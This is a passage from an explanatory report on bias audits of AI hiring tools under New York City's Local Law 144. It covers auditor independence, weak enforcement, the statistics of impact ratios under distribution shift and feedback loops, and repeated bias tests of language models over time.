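Published reports reveal little about how auditors obtained the data or what they left out. Groves and colleagues therefore interviewed 16 practitioners between July and December 2023, including auditors, lawyers, and consultants who prepare companies for an audit. The researchers had sent 42 invitations, partly through their own contacts, and some auditors with published reports declined. The interviews describe the first months of a new regime, and the interviewees have a commercial interest in how lawmakers regulate auditing. Some of the researchers had also commented on the rules as members of civil-society groups. The interviews are good evidence of the kinds of problems auditors meet, but not of how common those problems are.

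Auditors often had trouble getting data, since vendors don't have to hand over the scores and may consider them confidential. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive with the vendor" to get them, and others said non-disclosure agreements had blocked access. Another said some clients shared little at first but gave full access once early results pointed to a problem. An auditor whose early results look good may therefore never get the rest of the data.

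Some clients had never collected applicants' sex or ethnicity and concluded that their tools couldn't be biased. The interviewees said that auditors often inferred ethnicity or sex from applicants' names, although the rules prohibit this. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were men because the US population is split about evenly. That assumption provides no information about which applicants the tool selected.

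The rules also give auditors considerable freedom over which records to include. One auditor said that in bad faith "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", but added that they would never do so. The interviews don't establish that anyone has, but a reader of the published summary couldn't detect it, because the summary contains totals and not the underlying records.

### Who pays the auditor

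The employer or vendor usually chooses the auditor and pays the fee. Many of the auditors Groves and colleagues interviewed had worked with their clients before. Some also sold advice on data management, staff training or compliance with other laws, and two said this work paid better than helping companies conduct an audit. An auditor in this position could lose other work from the client, as well as the audit fee, by delivering an unwelcome result.

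Two interviewees thought payment could threaten independence. Two compared the regime unfavourably with financial auditing, where the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 prohibits auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Others said independence could go too far. One auditor had needed to work closely with clients on their data before a decent audit was possible. Such help may be needed to get good data, but an auditor who has designed a client's records is partly checking their own work. A company could avoid this problem by hiring one firm to prepare the data and another to audit them.

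The practitioners disagreed about who counts as an auditor. Two rejected the title because they thought an auditor must not give advice. Some employers had the audit done in-house and argued that another department was independent enough, but under the ISO/IEC definitions this is not a third-party audit.

An employer that dislikes one auditor's method can also look for another, which Gerchick and colleagues call "opinion shopping". They report no cases of it but treat it as a risk that future laws should address. The market is small, and three firms produced more than half of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues found, so losing a large client or vendor could hurt a firm. None of this shows that payment has changed the result of any particular audit. To test that, researchers would need to compare audits of the same tool by auditors with different financial ties.

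### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of how New York City had enforced Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. The reviewers interviewed officials, read procedures and records, and made test calls to 311, the city's information and complaints line. They concluded that enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

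The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the test calls never reached it. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. Most of the calls didn't appear in the city's system as complaints about hiring tools. The department received very few complaints and hadn't examined why. Misrouted calls may partly explain this, but rejected applicants also rarely know enough about a tool to realise they have grounds to complain.

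The department had also reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. The department hadn't used its own written procedure for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

This comparison is strong evidence that the department's checks were superficial, because both teams looked at the same companies. It is weaker evidence about how many employers broke the law, because the 17 findings were potential violations that nobody had fully investigated, and one company can account for several. Cornell researchers and the ACLU had also already identified the 32 companies as having published an audit, so the review couldn't show how many others should have published one.

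Timko and Schmidt wrote their summary for DCI, which sells bias audits and is the firm behind the duplicated results. Law firms such as DLA Piper also gain work when employers expect stricter enforcement. DCI and the law firms both have reason to emphasise the risk to employers, though their accounts agree on the main figures.

The department replied that it had limited resources and that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The second claim is hard to rely on because most test complaints were misrouted. The department fully accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations and part of another. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, technical help with reviews, and checks on whether employers renew their audits each year. It refused to research the low number of complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to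 investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller identified.

Since then, the department has become more aggressive in other areas. Under Sam Levine, who became commissioner in January 2026, it sued a delivery company over pay, took action against employment agencies that charged illegal fees, and announced a settlement of more than $5 million with food-delivery platforms. Gibson Dunn's April overview, *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026), describes no cases involving a hiring algorithm. The department did introduce monthly reporting and compliance monitoring alongside the delivery settlement to spot violations quickly, so it has some experience of checking companies more often than once a year.

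Hiring tools have since received more attention. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's strategy for AI emphasised enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November warning to clients, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees. These are signs of stricter enforcement to come, but it is still unclear whether the department has fined anyone under Local Law 144.

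### Flaws in the law and limits of auditing

The law has also had benefits. Outsiders found the random test scores and duplicated results only because companies had published their audits. One auditor interviewed by Groves and colleagues compared the law to a first pancake, which usually turns out badly but helps the cook make better ones. Another said that audits had led clients to document their AI systems and discuss them across the company. Neither the interviews nor the published audits show whether employers now treat applicants more fairly.

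Lawmakers could correct many of the faults without changing what an audit is. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with the authorities before using a tool, and that a public website keep every version of the audit. Audits would have to state the tool's version and the period of the data, and measure disparities at the cut-offs employers actually use. With a register, the city could notice when an employer's audit was more than a year old. It would still need to find employers that wrongly decide they are exempt, for example by asking vendors for customer lists.

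Groves and colleagues recommend duties for vendors as well as employers, so that auditors don't have to negotiate for data. They also suggest a public body to oversee auditors, like the one that supervises the auditors of US public companies. Such a body could limit what else auditors sell to their clients and punish misconduct. It wouldn't necessarily end the conflict of interest, because a company that chooses and pays its auditor can still switch to another. A regulator could assign auditors and pay them from a levy on employers, which would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit but give the regulator more work.

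Missing demographic data would be a problem for auditors under almost any law. Employers can explain why they ask for applicants' ethnicity and keep the answers away from recruiters, but some applicants will still decline to answer. An honest auditor can publish bounds on the result and say that it is uncertain. For a small group, the audit may be unable to reach a useful conclusion.

An audit of one tool also covers only part of the hiring process. The supermarket's CV tool might select men and women at equal rates, but a second tool might then reject more women after a video interview, or recruiters might call fewer women back. Auditors can follow applicants through every stage if they have the records, but that is a much broader audit than New York requires.

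## What a single assessment can establish in theory

Better laws could fix many of the faults in New York's published audits. But even a flawless audit measures selection rates at one point in time, and those rates depend on things that can change the next day.

### What an impact ratio depends on

A group's selection rate depends on the model, the cut-off and the people who apply. Let f be the model, which turns an applicant's details X into a score, and let c be the cut-off. For group g at time t:

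selection rate(g, t) = probability that f(X) ≥ c, for an applicant from group g at time t

An impact ratio compares the selection rates of two groups, which depend on the model, the cut-off and the set of applicants. An audit measures the ratio for one combination of these, and a change in any one of them can alter it.

Suppose each group's scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, and group B's mean is 0.2 lower than group A's. The table starts with group A's mean at 0 and makes one change at a time.

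| What changes | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the cut-off is 0 | 50.0% | 42.1% | 0.84 |
| The cut-off rises to 1 | 15.9% | 11.5% | 0.73 |
| A model update widens the gap in means to 0.3 | 50.0% | 38.2% | 0.76 |
| Every applicant scores 0.5 lower | 30.9% | 24.2% | 0.78 |

With the higher cut-off, the ratio falls below four-fifths although the model is unchanged. The gap shrinks from 7.9 to 4.4 percentage points, but it is now large relative to the smaller share of people who pass. The last row could describe a year in which a competitor hires the strongest applicants from both groups. The ratio falls below four-fifths even though this change affects both groups equally.

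*Decision aids for addressing the validity-adverse impact trade-off* (Sackett, De Corte and Lievens, 2009) tabulates this relationship for many gaps and selection rates. With a gap of 0.2, the ratio is 0.84 if the employer selects half of the majority group, 0.69 if it selects 10%, and 0.60 if it selects 1%. An auditor who has the individual scores can calculate the ratio at every plausible cut-off, so a single audit can deal with this problem. The problem is harder to deal with if the employer has no fixed cut-off. *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (Raghavan and Kim, 2024) points out that some employers interview applicants in order of rank until they make an offer.

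Chance can also affect whether a single audit finds a disparity. Sackett and colleagues consider an employer that selects 30 of 300 applicants, 60 of whom belong to a minority group. If the groups' scores don't differ, the ratio of their selection rates still falls below 0.8 in 24% of samples. If the minority group's mean score is 0.2 standard deviations lower, the expected ratio is about 0.69, but an audit of one hiring round would find a ratio of 0.8 or more, and so miss the disparity, 47% of the time.

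A rented model can change in two ways while keeping its name. In what Facchini calls version drift, the owner keeps the model but alters how it runs, for example with new safety filters or default settings. In product drift, the owner replaces or withdraws the model. Some updates leave the audited result intact, and *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) studies mathematically which ones do. The supermarket could hardly apply this analysis to its CV tool, because it can't see what an update has changed.

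### When the applicants or the job change

Researchers classify changes in data by what stays the same. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) gives a common classification based on the inputs (such as a CV) and the outcome the model should predict (such as whether someone would do the job well).

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but people with the same inputs are as likely as before to have a good outcome. For example, the supermarket might start advertising at a university and receive more CVs from students. These students are as suitable as earlier applicants with similar CVs. If the tool marks down short work histories and most of the new applicants are women, women's selection rate falls.

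*Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives the example of rising wages, which can gradually make a lending model that judges borrowers by income less accurate. If prices rise too, the same income no longer indicates the same ability to repay, so the relationship between income and repayment has changed as well as incomes themselves.

In label shift, the share of people with a good outcome changes, but suitable people still have the same kinds of inputs as before, and so do unsuitable people. Suppose a factory closes and more people in group B become unable to repay a loan. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, express a group's selection rate in terms of its base rate and the model's error rates:

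selection rate = base rate × true-positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate

Suppose a lender approves 80% of the applicants who would repay and 20% of those who would not, in both group A and group B. If half of each group would repay, the lender approves 50% of each, and the impact ratio (group B's approval rate divided by group A's) is 1. If the share of group B who would repay then falls to 30%, the lender approves 38% of group B (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2), and the ratio falls to 0.76. The two error rates are still equal across the groups, but precision in group B, the share of approved applicants who repay, drops from 80% to 63%.

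Asiaee and Aryan prove that a model with any predictive power can't keep selection rates equal under label shift, unless the changes in the two groups happen to offset each other. Equal error rates do carry over, which means New York's law requires the less durable measure. The proof assumes that people who would repay look the same on paper as before, but a recession that causes more defaults probably also affects the finances of people who still repay.

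Concept drift is a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes. If the supermarket installs self-checkouts, years of experience at a till may no longer predict who will be a good employee. In lending, a sudden economic crisis or a new loan policy can cause concept drift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls this the hardest type of shift, because no method can handle arbitrary changes in the relationship.

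Concept drift can also leave the impact ratio unchanged. If the supermarket receives the same kinds of CVs as before, the tool gives them the same scores and selects the same share of each group. It may still have become worse at identifying good employees, perhaps more so in one group. To notice this, someone has to check how the people it selected perform.

| Type of change | Selection rates and impact ratio | Error rates | Precision |
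|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Label shift | Can change | Stay the same | Can change |
| Concept drift, with the same inputs | Stay the same | Can change | Can change |

A model's test results can change with place as well as time. Raghavan and Kim point out that a model that selects groups at equal rates in New York may not do so in Atlanta, or in New York a few years later. They conclude that a company can't certify that a model passes such a test in general, only that it passes on particular data.

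Even the threshold for calling a system unfair may not transfer from one population to another. Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026), in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, simulated audits of decisions about people in different cities, where local labour markets and other legitimate factors also affect outcomes. The audits were meant to wrongly flag 5% of fair systems, but they flagged up to 21.0% when the threshold came from another population. When the researchers set the threshold separately for each population, the audits wrongly flagged between 3.4% and 6.2%. Those audits detected only 22.4% of the unfair systems, however, so passing one would be weak evidence of fairness.

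### When a system shapes its own data

In a feedback loop, a system's decisions affect the data it later receives. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, distinguish five types, according to whether a decision affects who applies, what people are actually like, what their records show, what later happens to them, or which examples developers use to retrain the model.

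If the supermarket's tool rejects most women, fewer women may apply the following year. Those who still apply might have unusually strong CVs, so the impact ratio could improve even as fewer women get jobs. If the provider retrains the tool on the supermarket's employees, the training data will not include how the rejected applicants would have performed. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that simple ways of handling these missing outcomes do not guarantee fairness.

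A prediction can also help bring about the outcome it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that charges customers more interest because a model rates them as risky. The higher payments make default more likely. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) shows that a model can therefore satisfy a fairness measure on its training data and fail it in use, even in the same population. It recommends judging models by how each person would have fared under a specified decision, such as a loan at the standard rate. This avoids the problem in principle, but an auditor has to estimate what would have happened to people who received a different decision.

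Feedback loops can also make a fair-looking policy harmful. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) models lending in which an applicant's credit score rises after repayment, falls after default and stays the same after rejection. Suppose repayment adds 10 points and default subtracts 40. Borrowers with a 90% chance of repaying gain 5 points on average, and those with a 70% chance lose 5. A lender could equalise approval rates between groups by lending to many people in a disadvantaged group who have a 70% chance of repaying. The lender would pass an audit of selection rates, but the group's average credit score could fall. This is one way standard fairness criteria can fail to help a disadvantaged group in the long run, a result that *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes.

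Pagan and colleagues find that feedback can also reduce bias, for example if a group that lenders had underestimated receives loans and repays them. An auditor with data from only one date can identify a possible feedback loop but can't measure its effect.

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Suppose the CV tool occasionally gives a good applicant a score of 0 because it misreads the file. An auditor submits 3,000 CVs and finds no such failure. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor can look for the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

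(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains the rule of three, which medical researchers use to put an upper limit on the rate of side effects that nobody in a trial experienced. By the same rule, if an AI system passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate is about 0.1%. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 1,000 failures. The true rate may be much lower or even zero, but the tests can't establish that.

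The limit is higher for small groups. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, notes that the rule also applies to subgroups. If only 60 of the 3,000 CVs came from Native American applicants, the upper limit on their failure rate would be 5%.

Language models in wide use process billions of queries a day, while typical test sets contain hundreds or thousands, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025). To learn more from each test, the researchers estimated each query's probability of triggering a failure, even when they had not observed one, and extrapolated from the riskiest queries. With 900 test queries, 86% of their forecasts of misuse risk among 90,000 queries were within a factor of ten of the true value. Such forecasts can help developers find dangerous weaknesses before release, but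 they are too rough to certify a low failure rate. They also depend on the test queries resembling those in real use.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, sets three conditions for drawing conclusions about real use from a test. There must be enough tests, the inputs must represent those in use, and good performance must extend beyond the examples tested. Three thousand slight variations on ten CVs would meet none of these conditions well, and the rule of three would set the upper limit on the failure rate too low.

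Kaur also argues against dismissing clean results. If a failure occurs in 1% of uses, a test with 299 independent inputs has a 95% chance of revealing it. One assessment can therefore rule out common failures with fairly few inputs. If the auditor can reproduce a failure, that also proves the system is capable of it, however few tests the auditor ran.

An audited firm may also behave differently when it knows that someone is testing it.

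### What carries over from an audit

Defects of design or documentation usually last until someone fixes them. If an auditor finds that the provider has no procedure for testing updates, or that the tool deducts points for every career break, the finding still holds when the applicants change, though the size of the resulting disparity may differ.

Large biases also tend to persist through small changes in use. If group B's mean score is half a standard deviation below group A's, the impact ratio is 0.62 when the employer selects half of group A and 0.76 when it selects three-quarters, according to Sackett and colleagues' figures. To raise the ratio above 0.8, the employer would have to select more than about 81% of group A. If it still selected half, the gap in means would have to shrink by about half to have the same effect. With a gap of only 0.2 standard deviations, a modest change in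 the cut-off can turn a pass into a fail.

A bias can even outlast the model in which an auditor found it. Facchini argues that models of the same class share some biases because developers train them on similar data. If so, a replacement from the same class may be biased in the same direction, although the old audit no longer gives the size of the bias. The theory is plausible and repeated audits can test it, but it shouldn't reassure anyone who needs an exact impact ratio.

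An assessment before deployment can also provide information that is hard to get later. Raghavan and Kim note that developers usually have data on outcomes, such as how long past employees stayed. An auditor can use these data to compare the model's accuracy across groups. This advantage is smaller if the data cover only people an employer hired.

### When one assessment is enough

One assessment can be enough for continued use if all these conditions hold:

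- The model, its instructions and the cut-off stay as they were in the audit, and someone can verify this.
- The applicants and the job stay similar enough that neither the selection rates nor the errors change much.
- The system's decisions have little effect on who applies later or on the data developers use to retrain it.
- The test resembled real use, included enough people from each group, and produced a result comfortably within the limit.
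- Any failure too rare for the test to detect would be tolerable at the number of uses planned.

A result with a comfortable margin can still hold after small changes. If the tool selects half of group A and the impact ratio is 0.97, the gap in mean scores is about 0.04 standard deviations. That gap would have to grow to about 0.25 before the ratio fell to 0.8. The confidence interval also has to be narrow, so a ratio of 0.97 from a few dozen applicants doesn't provide this margin.

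The conditions are easiest to meet for a single hiring round. Suppose the supermarket receives 5,000 applications for jobs in new shops. An auditor could examine every applicant's score before anyone receives a decision. If the supermarket then used exactly the scores and cut-off the auditor had examined, the audit would describe the actual selection, and no later model update could change that.

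If a tool runs for years on a rented model, the supermarket can't even verify the first condition without the owner's help.

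## Experiments that repeat the same audit later

An employer that rents a language model can't inspect it, but anyone with access can run the same test on two dates and compare the answers. Researchers have run such repeat tests since 2023, at first on maths, code and opinions, and more recently on bias.

### Early tests of changing models

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time, on the same questions. GPT-4's accuracy at deciding whether a number is prime fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%. GPT-4 answered 98% of the questions in an opinion survey in March but only 22% in June. GPT-3.5 still answered nearly all of them, but 27% of its answers changed. Running the same version twice changed only 3% to 7% of the answers, so chance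 can't explain most of the difference.

*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique of the paper's first version, concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that the paper gave no evidence of a decline in its capabilities, though many readers had concluded that the model was getting worse. Every number in the paper's maths test was prime. When the critics tried 500 composite numbers, the March version called almost all of them prime and the June version called almost all of them composite, so neither could reliably tell primes from composites. The revised paper includes composite numbers and still reports a drop, perhaps because it kept easy ones, such as even numbers, which the critics had left out. A bias audit measures behaviour, so it can go out of date even if the model is as capable as before.

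Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season*, asked twelve models more than 12,000 questions almost every day from July to November 2024. The answers shifted abruptly on three dates, and most changes were mild but lasting. An update to GPT-4o explains the shift on 2 October, but the researchers found no clear cause for the other two. One of these, on 3 September, appeared in several models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Two competitors are unlikely to change their models on the same day, so the cause may be how the researchers collected the answers.

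Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested how chatbots respond to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. When they called the same model name two months later, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed. However, they used only 14 opening messages, and the model name ends in "latest", so customers have reason to expect updates.

### The same startup pitch a year later

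Facchini measured whether models' treatment of different groups of startup founders had changed, which none of these studies did. Facchini prompted each model to act as an experienced venture capitalist and gave it a short pitch for a language-learning app, with the founder's name and university. The model had to decide whether to invest and, if so, how many euros.

As in a paired test, the pitch stayed the same while the founder changed. Facchini combined 36 names with six universities. The names signalled the founder's gender and one of six origins. Three of the universities were elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and three were less prestigious ones in the same countries (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology). Each model evaluated all 216 combinations 25 times, for 5,400 calls per run.

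Facchini tested four models in September 2025 and six in September 2026. Five weeks later, in October, Facchini tested six models again and added five other pitches. The study used 248,400 calls in total to models from five providers.

By September 2026, only one of the four original models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (the version dated 14 April 2025), was still available under its name. Google and Mistral had retired their models, and the company that hosted DeepSeek's had withdrawn it from the service Facchini used.

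The study reports each gap as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average amounts divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. By convention, a d of 0.2 is a small effect. In 2025 GPT-4.1 gave founders from elite universities an average of €16,950 more than other founders, a d of 0.47. A year later the gap was €12,966, a d of 0.37. The table shows six of the nine effects Facchini measured.

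| Effect on the amount GPT-4.1 invested (Cohen's d) | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French name, compared with white American | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Han Chinese name, compared with white American | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Chinese university, compared with US | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
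| British university, compared with US | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

A joint test of all nine effects found a significant change over the year (p = 0.005). The prompts were identical, so their wording can't have caused the change.

Which effects changed is less clear. If every call counts as a separate observation, the fall in the elite premium is significant after correction for testing nine effects (p = 0.029), and so is the disappearance of the advantage for French names. But the 5,400 calls used only 36 names, and the model may have reacted to something peculiar to a few of them. Facchini's stricter analysis treats each name as one unit. No single effect is then significant after correction, and the p-value for the fall in the elite premium rises to 0.585.

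Facchini's tests also rule out a change of 0.20 or more in the premiums for elite universities and for women, but not in the premium for French names. Someone who relied on the 2025 audit would still have been right that GPT-4.1 favoured elite graduates and women, and roughly right about how much, but might have been wrong about French names.

### When a new model takes over

The elite premium was positive in all 16 runs with the original pitch, ranging from 0.17 to 0.88. Across the six pitches, which included bookkeeping software and a marketplace for second-hand children's clothes, it was significant in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch. All three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol. The size of the premium was less stable across pitches. For most models, the largest premium was between 1.6 and 2.7 times the smallest.

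The nine effects, taken together, differed significantly between the old and new models in all four pairs. DeepSeek's effects changed most clearly. The old model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and gave funded elite founders €30,435 more than other funded founders. In the new model, these gaps were 33 percentage points and €9,403. An auditor who looked only at funded founders would have reported that the gap in euros had shrunk by more than two-thirds. But when rejected founders are counted as receiving nothing, the elite advantage more than doubled, from €31,421 to €75,055.

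Between Mistral's older and newer models, the elite premium rose from a d of 0.23 to 0.51, even though the gap in euros fell from €24,084 to €19,691. The d rose because the newer model's amounts varied much less. Auditors who compare two dates should therefore also report the gap in its original units.

Three of the four comparisons also span a year, so they can't separate the effect of a new model from other changes over that time. Facchini tested only OpenAI's two models on the same day. Of those two, the newer model's elite premium was almost twice as large in euros, but the difference was not significant after correction. The concern for an employer is that the audit on file still describes the old model after a new one has replaced it.

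Some results also changed within five weeks. Of the five models that Facchini tested twice under the same name that autumn, three showed no change that remained significant after correction. The elite gap in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 nearly doubled, from about €37,000 to €71,000, and that change remained significant. GPT-5.6 Sol's premium halved, but it had also moved from 0.27 to 0.42 between the two halves of a single run, so its results may just be unstable. With only one repeat per model, Facchini can't say whether Claude's change was a lasting shift or ordinary variation.

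A premium for elite degrees is also not a bias against a protected group, and some investors would defend it. Facchini chose it because it was large and present in every model. The prompt contained little else about the founders, so even a sensible judge might have relied on the university. The premium's persistence is therefore weak evidence that racial or gender bias also persists. The results for gender are closer to what a bias audit measures. Women received more than men in all 16 runs, with a d between 0.07 and 0.54. The results for origin are weaker evidence because each group had only three names per gender and Facchini did not check how people perceive them.

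### Version drift, product drift and evidence anchoring

Providers' own documents contain examples of both version drift (the same model, run differently) and product drift (a replaced or withdrawn model). In July 2026 Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 with the same weights and a new safety filter, which is version drift. Google announced on 8 October 2026 that requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash now go to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is product drift. The change in GPT-4.1 could be either kind, since the outputs alone can't show whether OpenAI altered the settings or substituted another model.

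According to Facchini's theory of evidence anchoring, whether an old audit result can still serve as evidence depends on who controls changes to the model and on whether the bias belongs to one model or to a whole class of similar models. When a provider changes a rented model, a bias common to the class may persist, but the audit's figures no longer apply because they describe only the earlier model. Facchini proposes auditing successive models as a class, or requiring providers to keep versions fixed and name the model in every response.

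The theory is plausible, but the study tests it only partly. Facchini developed it after seeing the data from September 2025 and September 2026, so those results could not have refuted it. Only the prediction that the elite premium would be positive for every pitch came before the data it concerned, and three of the 36 combinations failed to support it. Two other predictions required only that effects change in some direction, which is easy to satisfy with nine effects. The study also covers only rented models and a bias they share. Because the size of the bias varied so much between models, a class audit would be of limited use to an employer that must publish an impact ratio.

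### How much notice providers give

Facchini also examined public documents from the five providers and from Together AI, which hosted DeepSeek's models. The table compares the notice they promise before retiring a generally available model with what happened to the models in the study.

| Company | Stated notice | Model in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | GPT-4.1: 3 months |
| Google | None for stable models | Gemini 2.0 Flash: about 3.5 months |
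| Mistral | 6 months | Mistral Large 2411: 3 months |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | DeepSeek-V3.1: only the removal date is on record |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1: no retirement before September 2027 |

OpenAI and Mistral each gave half the notice they had promised. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company didn't give a reason. The promises appear in documentation that providers can edit at any time, and none of the contracts guarantees a stable model. An employer in New York can rely on an audit for a year, which is twice as long as even a six-month notice period.

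These notice periods concern retirement, so they don't help with version drift. OpenAI says that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter an unchanged model's output, but it doesn't publish the dates. Facchini was the only person coding the documents, used a language model to help, and read only public terms. A large customer may be able to negotiate better terms.

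### Other repeated tests of bias

Most other studies run the same test on several generations of models at about the same time. They can show what happens when a provider replaces a model, but not whether a model changes while keeping its name.

Gao and colleagues found that the gender gap, like the racial gap in their paired test, reversed after GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 percentage points. Of the twelve later models, ten favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two showed no significant gap. The study includes only one model from 2023, but its results are evidence against a general rule that a bias persists when the model changes.

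In other studies, measured bias rises and falls from one model to the next. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) tested five OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and found no steady improvement. Bias often increased again in GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) repeated two earlier tests on ten models released between April 2025 and June 2026. In one test, the models guessed whether a man or a woman had written a stereotyped phrase, and in the other they judged moral dilemmas about sacrificing someone. Most models showed some bias, but they differed in which gender they favoured and how strongly.

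There is also evidence that bias can remain stable between versions. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compared four generations of Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images, by asking for pictures of people in various occupations. Men appeared in 77.0% of the images from version 1.5 and 77.3% of those from version 2.1. With 2,000 images from each, a true difference of more than about three points is unlikely. In the next generation, SDXL, the share rose to 81.0%. An audit of version 1.5 would therefore have given the right figure for version 2.1 but not for SDXL.

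*AfriStereo* (2025) found that nine of eleven language models significantly preferred stereotypes about Africans, and that models from 2023 and 2024 were about as biased as those from 2019 to 2022, or more so. The researchers suggest that the bias comes from persistent patterns in the training data. Developers may have worked harder to correct racial and gender bias in hiring than to correct stereotypes about Africans or a preference for elite universities. That could explain why some biases reversed and others lasted, but none of these studies tested this explanation.

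A repeated test can also be too small to show either stability or change. Vohra and Ravikiran gave five recent models the original materials from an earlier study of charitable-aid decisions. The gaps were in the same direction as before, but the confidence intervals included zero, so the old bias might have persisted, grown or disappeared.

### Telling a real change from noise

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) recommends starting with a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model. The difference should be close to zero, and its size shows how much variation to expect by chance. Researchers should also state the smallest change their test can reliably detect. Kaplan criticises earlier studies of deployed models for omitting this, and considers that, of those studies, the reruns by Chen and colleagues come closest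 to a null test.

Facchini's study meets part of this standard. The provider could have changed the model in the five weeks before the repeat, so the repeat is not a true null test. Comparing the two halves of each run is a better test, and the elite premium differed between them by less than 0.06 in 14 of 16 runs. GPT-4.1's fall of 0.10 over a year is slightly larger than that. Facchini also calculates that the stricter analysis by name could reliably detect only changes of at least 0.18 in the elite premium, so its failure to confirm the fall isn't evidence that the premium stayed the same.

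Kaplan's experiments show that a test can miss a change even in a model that researchers have deliberately altered. Kaplan trained two small models on medical advice, varying the share that was harmful. In a preliminary run, the overall score across seven traits did not move, although two of the traits shifted clearly. One of the models could reason step by step before answering. Its answers worsened steadily as the share of harmful advice rose when reasoning was off, but barely changed until the share reached 90% when reasoning was on.

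The supermarket's auditor should therefore record whether the CV tool's model reasons before it scores an applicant, and use the same setting when repeating the test. If the provider might later switch reasoning off to save money, the auditor should test the tool both ways.

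## Outcome data from deployed systems

Researchers need records of real decisions to learn whom a deployed system has turned away, because tests with invented people can show only how a model behaves. Vendors rarely release such records. One exception is pymetrics, a US company that screens job applicants with online games. University researchers audited its software in 2020, and a second team later obtained the results of more than four million real applications.

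### How pymetrics tested its models

*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes how the company built a model for a job. First, 50 to 100 of the employer's best-performing employees played the games. A data scientist then trained a model to distinguish their play from that of other people in the company's database. An applicant who played like the successful employees got a high score.

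Before releasing a model, pymetrics used it to score a "bias group" of more than 10,000 past players who had stated their sex and ethnicity, with each sex and ethnic group equally represented. The company deployed the model only if no impact ratio fell below 0.8, the four-fifths threshold, at either of two cut-offs. If no model passed, the company reconsidered with the employer which employees' data to train on, or gave up on building one.

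pymetrics said that it also repeated the test every year on the people who had actually applied, and replaced any model that failed. In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) compares an AI audit to the safety tests of a new car before someone drives it.

### What the outside auditors examined

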